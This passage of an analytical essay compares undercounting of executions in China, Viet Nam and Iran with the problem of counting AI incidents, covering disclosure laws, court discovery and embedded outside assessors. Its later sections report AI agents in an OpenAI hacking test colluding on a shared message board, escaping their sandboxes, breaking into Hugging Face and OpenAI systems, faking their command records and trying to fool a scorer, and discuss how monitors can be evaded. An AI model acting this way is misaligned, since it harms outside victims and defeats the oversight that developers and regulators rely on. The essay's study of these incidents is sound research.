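Reporting has changed. Smith, Robertson and Trevaskes (2022), in *(Not) Talking about Capital Punishment in the Xi Jinping Era*, searched every article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, from 1946 to 2021. On average, 74 articles a year mentioned the death penalty. The number rose to about 125 a year in 2013–2015 and then stayed below the average for five years, the longest such period since the Cultural Revolution. Many of these articles concern policy or foreign cases, so they are only an indirect measure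 of how many executions the press reports.

Court records have also been an unreliable basis for counting, because the authorities choose which decisions to publish. In 2016 Dui Hua expanded its log with decisions from a Supreme People's Court website, but the authorities took such decisions offline in 2021 and restored them a year later. In February 2024, a month after a United Nations review of China's human rights record, the court posted 86 more, covering 93 people. Dui Hua found no Uyghurs or foreigners among them, although China had executed a South Korean in 2023.

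### What Viet Nam disclosed

The Chinese comparisons all rest on estimates. Viet Nam offers a better test because its Ministry of Public Security released an actual total. A ministry report dated 4 January 2017 gave 429 executions between August 2013 and June 2016, according to *Death Penalty* (2017) by the Vietnam Committee on Human Rights (VCHR), a campaign group that publishes from Paris. That is an average of about 147 a year over 35 months.

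Outside groups had found very few of these executions. Amnesty International's *Death Sentences and Executions 2014* (2015) lists "3+" executions for Viet Nam. *Capital punishment remains for crimes*, by the anti-death-penalty group Hands Off Cain, reports at least eight executions in 2013, three in 2014 and one in 2015. The group could confirm none in the first half of 2016. The ministry's total is 36 times the group's count of 12 for the whole period.

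The small counts also suggested a decline that probably did not happen. The execution in August 2013 was news because it was Viet Nam's first by lethal injection and ended a two-year pause. Later executions presumably attracted less interest. An apparent decline a decade earlier may also not have been real. Viet Nam typically executed 80 to 100 people a year until 2004, when it made reporting information on the death penalty an offence. Executions then "apparently decreased", in Hands Off Cain's words.

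A leaked figure was much closer to the true number than the outside counts were. The Vietnam Human Rights Network, citing internal exchanges between state agencies, reported 162 executions in the first nine months of 2014. That leaves 267 of the ministry's 429 for the other 26 months, or about ten a month. The faster pace in 2014 makes sense because more than 700 prisoners had been waiting when executions resumed. Amnesty's "3+" for the year was correct as a minimum, but readers could not tell from it that the true number was probably above 160.

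Outsiders could also have seen the problem from official statements. In October 2015 the justice minister told the National Assembly that 684 people were on death row, 58 fewer than in 2014. A deputy chief justice had said that courts sentenced some 200 people to death each year. If 200 prisoners arrived and the total still fell by 58, about 258 must have left. The leaked figures show only 53 new death sentences in nine months, or about 70 a year, which would mean about 128 departures. The ministry's later figures suggest that only about 23 prisoners a year died in their cells or won a retrial. Subtracting them leaves between 105 and 235 people whom the state either executed or spared by commuting their sentences, compared with a published count of one execution for 2015.

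A multiplier that worked well for 2013–2016 may no longer fit Viet Nam. On 30 November 2026 the country's top court announced that it had commuted the death sentences of "thousands of individuals", according to Death Penalty Information Center's *Vietnam Commutes “Thousands” of Death Sentences* (2026). The ministry had counted 681 people on death row in June 2016, so the number of condemned prisoners seems to have nearly tripled, at least.

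### Iran's shrinking disclosure share

In Iran, by contrast, the government announces fewer executions than outside groups count. Iran Human Rights publishes the share of the executions it records each year that were officially announced, which approximates the share of all executions that the government discloses. It averaged 25% in 2016–2021 and was 12% in 2022, 15% in 2023, 9.7% in 2024 and 6.9% in 2025. The true shares are lower, because the group's totals are minimum counts. Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* (2026) gives a larger total for 2025, at least 2,159, which lowers that year's share to about 5%.

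The share was higher still in 2014, when Amnesty International recorded 289 officially announced executions, 38% of the 753 counted by Iran Human Rights. Amnesty used 289 as its figure for Iran and mentioned the hundreds of unacknowledged executions only in the text. It therefore applied different counting rules to Iran in 2014 and 2025, and comparing the two figures directly would greatly exaggerate the increase.

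Suppose someone in 2021 had noticed that Iran announced a quarter of its executions and had estimated later totals by multiplying official announcements by four. The authorities announced about 125 executions in 2023 and 113 in 2025, so the estimate would have fallen by about 10%, from 500 to 452. Iran Human Rights recorded 834 executions in 2023 and 1,639 in 2025, nearly twice as many.

The share that the authorities announce also changes within a single year. In March 2025 they announced one of the 62 executions that Iran Human Rights recorded, and in October they announced 24 of 222. The share varies even more by offence. The authorities announced three of 795 drug executions, which would require a multiplier of 265, and 110 of the other 844, which would require a multiplier of about eight. A change in the overall share can therefore partly reflect a different mix of crimes.

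### Why a fixed multiplier fails

| Case | Smaller figure | Fuller figure | Ratio | Type of fuller figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam, August 2013 to June 2016 | 12, counted by Hands Off Cain | 429 | 36 | Government disclosure |
| Viet Nam, 2014 | 3, counted by Amnesty International | about 147 | 49 | Government disclosure, averaged over 35 months |
| China, 2002 | 1,060, counted by Amnesty International | 12,000 | 11 | Estimate |
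| China, October 2009 to September 2010 | 700, counted by Dui Hua | about 5,000 | 7 | Estimate |
| Iran, 2014 | 289, officially announced | 753 | 2.6 | Another minimum count |
| Iran, 2016–2021 | 25% officially announced, on average | 2,200 | 4 | Another minimum count |
| Iran, 2025 | 113, officially announced | 1,639 | 14.5 | Another minimum count |

Only the Vietnamese rows compare an outside count with a government's own figure. For China in 2002, the ratio would be 9 with Chen Zhonglin's figure of nearly 10,000 and 14 with the estimate of 15,000. Amnesty warned that its count of 1,060 reflected levels of reporting rather than real trends. It gave the example of Yunnan, where it had recorded 17 executions in 2002, yet by March 2003 the province had bought 18 mobile execution vehicles at about $60,000 each. Amnesty stopped estimating Chinese executions partly because the Chinese authorities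 had misrepresented its figures.

Someone with a minimum count of 100 could use this table to justify an estimate of 260 or 4,900. Averaging the ratios would not help, because they reflect different reporting conditions. Viet Nam criminalized reporting, China lets its newspapers cover selected cases, and informants in Iran's prisons talk to groups abroad. The sample is also skewed, because a ratio exists only where someone eventually produced a fuller figure.

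A fixed multiplier doesn't help in following a trend either. Multiplying every year's count by eleven leaves the percentage change from year to year the same, including any part of it that came from changes in reporting. The larger numbers only make it look as though someone has corrected for the missing cases.

For AI incidents, this rules out borrowing a multiplier from executions. It is also risky to apply one developer's multiplier to another, or last year's to this year. If a company began announcing twice as many of its incidents, the old multiplier would double its estimated total, even if its systems behaved as before. A multiplier has to come from recent evidence about the same kind of event. Kinds that get very different publicity, such as drug executions and public hangings in Iran, need separate multipliers. Capture–recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete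 lists, is one way to recalculate the multiplier each time.

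## How AI developers differ from secretive states, and what data they release

Dui Hua has to estimate Chinese executions because the Chinese government will not release the number. AI developers publish some figures on misuse and failures, and courts and regulators can get others. Since October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside researchers examine some of their internal records. Someone counting AI incidents can therefore get part of the total without estimating it. The comparison with executions also assumes that the responsible institution knows its own total, that insiders take grave risks by talking, and that nobody can force the institution to answer. Each assumption is only partly true of AI developers.

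### What developers do not know

When a state executes a prisoner, officials handle the judgment, the order and the body, whereas an AI developer has to notice an incident before it can record it. Typically, software scans the logs of what AI agents have done and flags suspicious actions for people to check. The developer misses an incident if no log covers it, if the software does not flag it, or if a reviewer wrongly dismisses the flag.

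METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has looked for weaknesses in this kind of monitoring. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that also found several new vulnerabilities. These tests show that harmful actions could get past the monitors, but not how many did.

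METR also warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour. Chinese officials hide their execution records from the public, but those records are presumably accurate. An AI agent that can edit its own logs might leave even its developer with a false record.

A candid developer's internal total is therefore also a minimum count, provided someone has removed the false alarms. The total can grow later, because a developer that has kept its old logs can search them again with improved detection software and find incidents from months earlier. OpenAI found the Australian break-in this way, two months after it happened. Anyone who asks a developer for a total should also ask what date it was correct and which systems the monitoring covered.

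### What insiders risk

In China, passing state secrets to foreigners normally carries five to ten years in prison, but courts can impose a life sentence in serious cases and death if the harm to the state is grave enough. An AI employee who describes an incident to an outsider normally risks dismissal and a lawsuit for breach of contract, and sometimes stands to lose a lot of money. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the threat after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported it in Vox.

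Employees who take documents could also face prosecution for stealing trade secrets. US federal law exempts people who pass a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, also bars retaliation against employees whose work involves assessing or managing the gravest risks. They can report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The European Union's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and its AI Office runs a confidential channel for reports.

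Most of these protections help regulators more than they help outside researchers trying to count incidents. An engineer who sends an internal incident log to a journalist is not using any of the reporting routes in SB 53. A customer support worker who notices that an AI assistant keeps deleting files probably falls outside the law, because deleting files is far from catastrophic. Whistleblowers can supply detailed evidence about individual cases, including ones the developer wanted to hide, but the public may see only the summary that California's attorney general must publish each year from January 2027, without identifying details.

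A secret can also last a long time when many employees know it. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and stole details about the company's technology. Executives told the staff that April, but the public didn't learn of it until *The New York Times* reported it about fifteen months later, in July 2024. No AI system caused the theft, so it was not an AI incident, but the delay shows that a lack of leaks is poor evidence that nothing happened.

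### Suing a developer for its records

US courts can make AI developers hand over records, but nobody has obtained anything comparable from China's Supreme People's Court. During discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. *The New York Times* has used this against OpenAI, which it accuses of infringing its copyright. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. Another order, in November, required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a higher-ranking judge upheld that order in January 2026.

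A sample of 20 million conversations would very likely contain evidence of many AI incidents unrelated to copyright. But the newspaper's lawyers and experts can use the conversations only for the lawsuit, and only under the court's confidentiality rules. If one of them found a conversation in which ChatGPT helped a fraudster, an outside researcher counting incidents would probably never learn of it.

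Discovery also covers only what is relevant to the claims and proportionate to the case. Parents who sue over a chatbot's part in their child's suicide can reasonably ask about similar deaths and the company's warnings, but a judge has little reason to order the company to hand over records of computer break-ins. Many cases end before the public sees much evidence. In January 2026, Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by several families, including that of Megan Garcia, whose son had killed himself.

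Companies can shield some incident reports from discovery by having their lawyers commission the investigation, because confidential legal advice is exempt. In 2020, however, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a large data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. The report went to the plaintiffs' lawyers but was not released to the public.

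Researchers counting AI incidents can use a lawsuit's complaint, any exhibits the judge leaves unsealed, and testimony if there is a trial. A complaint is only one side's allegation, but it often includes dates and names that news reports leave out.

### Legal duties to report

Three laws require or will soon require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents without waiting for a lawsuit.

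| Law | In force | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication of incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority in the urgent cases | Annual anonymous summary, starting in January 2027 |
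| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets the most detailed timetable. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and send a final version within 60 days of resolving it. The reports include the chain of events and an analysis of the cause. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the EU's AI Act.

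The AI Office could therefore have very good files on individual incidents, but it has to protect the confidential business information in them. EU citizens and residents can request documents from the European Commission, which can refuse if publication would harm a company's commercial interests. A request for the number of reports received, with no names, would be more likely to succeed than a request for the reports themselves.

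The deadlines do not help with incidents that nobody detects, because they start only when the developer learns that its model was involved (under the EU code) or discovers the incident (under SB 53). A 15-day or 72-hour limit would have shortened OpenAI's four-week delay in notifying Australia only if the event had met the legal definition. Californian officials had already decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it.

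California exempts the individual reports from its public records law, so the public will have to rely on the annual summary. The first is due in less than a month and will combine all developers. Suppose it gives seven incidents, and a counter has confirmed four events from news reports that would also meet the legal definition. The combined total could be anywhere from seven, if the summary includes all four, to 11, if it includes none. Without dates or company names, the counter can't tell how many overlap and has to publish seven as the minimum. If the summary gives zero, that will mean only that the state received no reports that met its definition.

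### Figures that developers publish themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic publish case studies of people misusing their models, mostly for fraud, hacking and propaganda. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts. The studies describe the methods of misuse well, but the developers choose which cases to include, and a "network" could be responsible for one scam or hundreds.

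The studies also tend to leave out the details needed to avoid counting the same incident twice. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic did not name the victims, so if one of them announces a break-in, an outsider may not be able to tell that both accounts describe the same event.

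Totals are even harder to interpret. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, and OpenAI publishes how many reports it sends. It sent 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. The number of pieces of content those reports covered rose only about 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559. OpenAI attributed the rise to greater capacity for reviewing material, more features that accept images, and more users. All three explanations are plausible, but an outsider can't work out how much each contributed, or whether abuse per user increased.

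Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans in each half-year and how many of their owners appeal. The ban total mostly measures enforcement, because one fraudster may open many accounts and some bans follow violations that hurt nobody. The total could help estimate incidents if the company also published a random sample of bans with the reason for each, which would show what share involved harm.

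Developers have also published rates of risky conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people a week. Most of these conversations are no more than hazards, because they do not show that the system made anything worse. The figure is still valuable because outsiders could not have produced it from news reports, but it depends on how OpenAI's software and reviewers classify what people write.

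### Anthropic's terms for METR

For years outside evaluators mainly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's use of such testing back to GPT-4. OpenAI later gave early versions of o3 to the American and British AI safety institutes and to private organisations including METR and Apollo Research, according to its answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Such tests show what a model does in an artificial task, so they reveal little about incidents that have already happened during training or inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

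In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would work inside the company with employee-like access, and that one of their tasks would be to "report incidents". Such reports would be closer to what someone counting incidents needs. Gyges (2026) quotes Amodei's promise in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR can't fulfil it.

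Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. The arrangement began in October. Six employees of the evaluator METR have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

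According to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*), METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal communications and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

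As written, these terms would let METR publish how many incidents Anthropic recorded in a period and how many of those it disclosed. That would give a disclosure rate based on the developer's own records, which neither Amnesty nor Dui Hua has ever had for China. The counts would contain no customer data or model design, but the legal category might be more of an obstacle if Anthropic's lawyers run its incident investigations. METR has not promised to publish these counts, but somebody could ask for them.

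Gyges objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its finances are less of a worry because it is funded by donations, though developers have given it free access to their models. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments. The objection about revocable access is harder to answer, because Anthropic can presumably stop inviting METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners. This matters most for the incidents that would embarrass Anthropic most, and an outside count of leaks and victims' reports would be a useful check on those incidents.

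### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Each assessor has its own subject and terms, and some could contribute much more than others to a count of incidents.

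METR's first task comes closest to looking for undetected incidents. It will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which include looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR will be able to read records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged, and it will choose what to search for within the agreed limits. If it finds incidents that the monitors overlooked, the public could learn something about OpenAI's detection rate, though only for one training run.

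Apollo Research reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them. One claim they will test is that no model has attempted this during internal use. A single well-documented attempt would disprove it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

When an OpenAI employee mentions an incident in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule somewhat resembles Iran Human Rights' demand for a second source, except that the company under examination can be that source. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Apollo might therefore be able to publish the number of refusals, much as Iran Human Rights disclosed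 that it had excluded 553 reports.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review how OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. Its staff can read many transcripts from earlier training and testing, as well as the models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot.

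Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its review includes at least one. This restriction matters a great deal for incident counts. The agents that accessed Australian government websites were in training and testing at the time, and if Transluce found a similar case involving an unreleased model, the agreement would keep it out of the public report. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management would know about the case.

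Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. It will publish some of what it learns, but nothing in the terms suggests that it will count incidents.

Critics quickly pointed out that this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

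The Slack restriction is probably worse for counting than it sounds, because people tend to discuss a strange event informally before anyone opens a file on it, and some events never get a file. An assessor who sees only formal records will miss those events, just as a researcher who relies on China's published court judgments misses the judgments that courts chose not to publish.

Findings may also arrive late. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible when a report describes a security flaw, but it means a year's incidents may still be coming out well into the next year. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Someone counting incidents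 could follow a trend with quarterly reports, whereas pilots of six weeks or four months will give isolated observations.

### What redactions can hide

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Two METR publications from 5 November 2026, neither about incidents, give some evidence of how redaction works in practice. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and describe which conclusions depended on it.

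For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, far more than the narrow categories it announced in October. An earlier agreement may have governed the work. Outsiders cannot tell how much difference the newer terms make until METR publishes something under them.

The other publication is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, which had also read a private version of the report, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two, and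 it thought the true figure was plausibly above two. The public wording was defensible, but it hid this uncertainty. Similarly, a developer with several doubtful cases in its files could defensibly write "we know of no serious incidents".

Anthropic has also refused to show the missing evidence to a parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked for the unredacted METR report in November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day and asked for a confidential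 copy by 11 December. He pointed out that reasons for withholding material from the public don't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it secret.

Assessors also keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest one METR's own researchers refer to unreleased models only by codename. Developers would be unlikely to give METR access without such rules, but the rules also mean that an outsider counting incidents can't get the number by asking someone at METR privately. The number has to be published in a report, and someone has to want it included before the assessors decide what they will cover.

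### Asking before estimating

Dui Hua sends lists of named prisoners even to the Chinese government, and has received answers on nearly half the people listed. An official can answer a question about a named person more easily than one about the national total. Someone counting AI incidents could send developers similar lists of suspected incidents, with the date and a short description of each, and ask whether the company has a record of them.

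The counter should also ask the developer for totals, and has to define "incident" and specify a period or the answer will be useless. The most useful figures would be how many incidents the developer detected, how many of those it disclosed, and what share of its AI systems' activity it monitors. If the developer refuses, the counter can ask the developer's outside assessors to include the figures in their reports, and ask regulators how many incident reports they have received.

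In the earlier example of the company whose AI assistant deletes customers' files, outsiders had confirmed six deletions, the company had announced three, and a former employee's guess that it announces one in four gave an estimate of 12. An assessor might then report that the company's own records contain ten deletions. If those ten include all six confirmed deletions, the minimum count rises to ten, and the company has disclosed 30% of the deletions it knows about, so the counter no longer needs the former employee's guess. If the records include only five of the six, the minimum count is 11, and the company's monitoring missed at least one deletion.

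The practical rule is to ask the company first and estimate only what remains, which is the number of deletions that neither the company nor any outsider noticed. This is still hard, but it is a smaller problem than estimating all undisclosed deletions. How much remains depends on why the incidents are missing from the public list.

| Missing incidents | Channels that can reach them | Who sees the details | What is left to estimate |
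|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows and withholds them | Legal reports, whistleblowers, court discovery, outside assessors | Mostly regulators, lawyers and assessors | Incidents below the legal thresholds, or behind redactions and settlements |
| The developer publishes only totals | Questions to the developer about definitions and overlaps; a published sample of cases | The developer, and sometimes a clearinghouse or regulator | How many separate incidents the total contains, and how many are already on public lists |
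| Nobody has detected them yet | New searches of old logs, tests of monitoring, METR's review of OpenAI's training run | The developer and its assessors | Most of them, because these searches cover only part of the activity |
| The developer could never have seen them | Victims, banks, police and examiners of seized computers | Whoever investigates the case | Nearly all of them, without the developer's help |

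## Deciding what counts as one AI incident

An execution has one victim and one date, so Amnesty and Iran Human Rights can disagree about evidence but still agree on what they are counting. An AI incident may have hundreds of victims or none, and it can go on for weeks before anyone notices. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 ran one campaign, tried about thirty break-ins and succeeded in a few. A researcher could count the whole campaign as one incident, or could count each attempted break-in, each successful one, each account the group opened or each conversation it had with Claude.

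Anyone counting incidents has to decide five things before reading the reports: the unit of counting, how much harm an event must do, how large a part the AI must have played, whether events during testing count, and which date assigns an event to a period. Otherwise, it is easy to drift towards whichever rule gives the expected total. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test case for these choices because both companies and an outside investigator published detailed accounts of it.

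### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and use security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in its own sandbox, closed off from the internet and the other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Two models took part in what followed: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a more restricted form, and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent.

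METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents looked for ways to cheat when they got stuck on tasks that were impossible by mistake. On 8 July, one of them started a message board inside a software store that the agents shared. About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They spent most of their effort trying to fool the scoring program, which they believed would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

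The agents also found a way onto the internet. On 10 July one of them found exposed Hugging Face login credentials that worked, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents had joined an attack on the company, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process data for Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

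Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about agents attacking OpenAI's own research computers. According to OpenAI, the agents took full control of one machine and then broke into connected systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and the two companies concluded that they were probably seeing the same attack. OpenAI told the public the next day.

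### One set of facts, several totals

These facts support totals from one to more than 17,000.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Connected chain of actions | 1 |
| Main target: Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own research computers | 2 |
| Outside service that the agents entered | 5 |
| Agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | about 700 |
| Agent that used the message board | about 1,200 |
| Action in Hugging Face's log of the attack | more than 17,000 |

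The count of two incidents follows OpenAI's division of events. OpenAI writes that the actions against its systems did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. That is hard to dispute for the actions on 19 July, since the break-in had ended six days earlier, but the later attack could still have depended on the earlier one. OpenAI also reports that agents from a different unreleased model, in a separate test run, found security keys and code left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control. Anyone who treats this as a link between the attacks would count one incident.

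Counting each outside service that the agents entered as one incident gives five incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its agents got into accounts on four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed those four only on 28 July, a week after its first announcement, so this count would have risen from one to five.

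Victims are harder to count in this incident than in executions. The agents took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The victim could be the customer, Modal, or both. The agents also collected exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and anyone counting victims would have to decide whether to include each of those users.

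The figure of 700 counts every agent as a separate offender, although some may have joined only briefly. It also depends on how many agents OpenAI chose to launch. With half as many, the same break-in might have counted as 350 incidents. The number is approximate, because METR had more material than its staff could read in six days and relied heavily on AI tools that it says are often unreliable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supplies the largest figure, the 17,000 logged events, which measures activity more than harm because an agent that repeats the same action a hundred times adds a hundred events.

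California seems to be using a much coarser unit. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. A researcher would have to find out how the state's lawyers separated one incident from the next before comparing that count with any other list.

### Four definitions and two events

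The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes actual harm. A chain of actions can therefore count as one incident, but the definition does not require counting it that way.

The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. It therefore counts unproven allegations and near misses, including some events that the OECD classifies only as hazards.

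The two legal definitions are much narrower. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher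 catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The break-in at Hugging Face and another event from the same week show how much these definitions differ. The other event began on 9 July, when agents planted a doctored program under a trusted name in OpenAI's software store, where other tests could have picked it up. OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran it.

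| Definition | Break-in at Hugging Face | Planted program alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, or a broken limit | Incident | Incident |
| OECD | Probably an incident | Hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Probably an incident, as a near harm |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful | No |
| California's SB 53 | No, according to state officials | No |

The break-in probably meets the OECD's definition because Hugging Face lost private code and had to repair its systems, although it is debatable whether that is harm to property. The EU's definition also requires the harm to be serious. The AI Act exempts research and testing of a model before it goes on the market, which may put the unreleased model entirely outside the Act. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack makes it less certain that the exemption applies.

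SB 53's provision on deception is the hardest to judge. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had faked part of those records, so that they seemed to run one command while running another. ExploitGym is a hacking test and was not designed to provoke this. But where the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the automated scorer and never mentioned fooling people, and METR saw only small trials of the technique. It would be hard to argue that this alone showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California then sued over an event that its officials had placed below the reporting threshold. A company can be liable for something it had no duty to report, so a count of SB 53 reports can miss incidents that the state considers serious enough to take to court.

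The broad threshold, which counts either harm or a broken limit, is more practical for an outside count, provided the counter marks which incidents caused proven harm. Outsiders can often establish that an agent went somewhere it was forbidden to go long before anyone knows what damage it did. But developers set many of the limits themselves, so a company with strict rules will have more broken limits than a careless company with few rules. Comparisons between developers should therefore use only the incidents with proven harm.

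### The AI's part, testing and dates

At Hugging Face the AI's part is clear, because no person told the agents to attack. Other cases are less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, describes a week in November when cyber incidents increased, and the explanations included AI overloading a system and hurried security fixes crashing one. AI agents that take down a website by flooding it with requests have done the damage themselves. But if an engineer crashes the site while rushing to fix a flaw because attackers might use AI to exploit it first, AI is only part of the reason for the rush. The OECD's word "indirectly" might cover both cases. A conservative counter would include an event only if an AI system carried out a step that caused the harm or broke the limit. This rule includes a phone call made with a cloned voice, but excludes the hurried fix and a fraudster's letter in which a chatbot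 only corrected the spelling.

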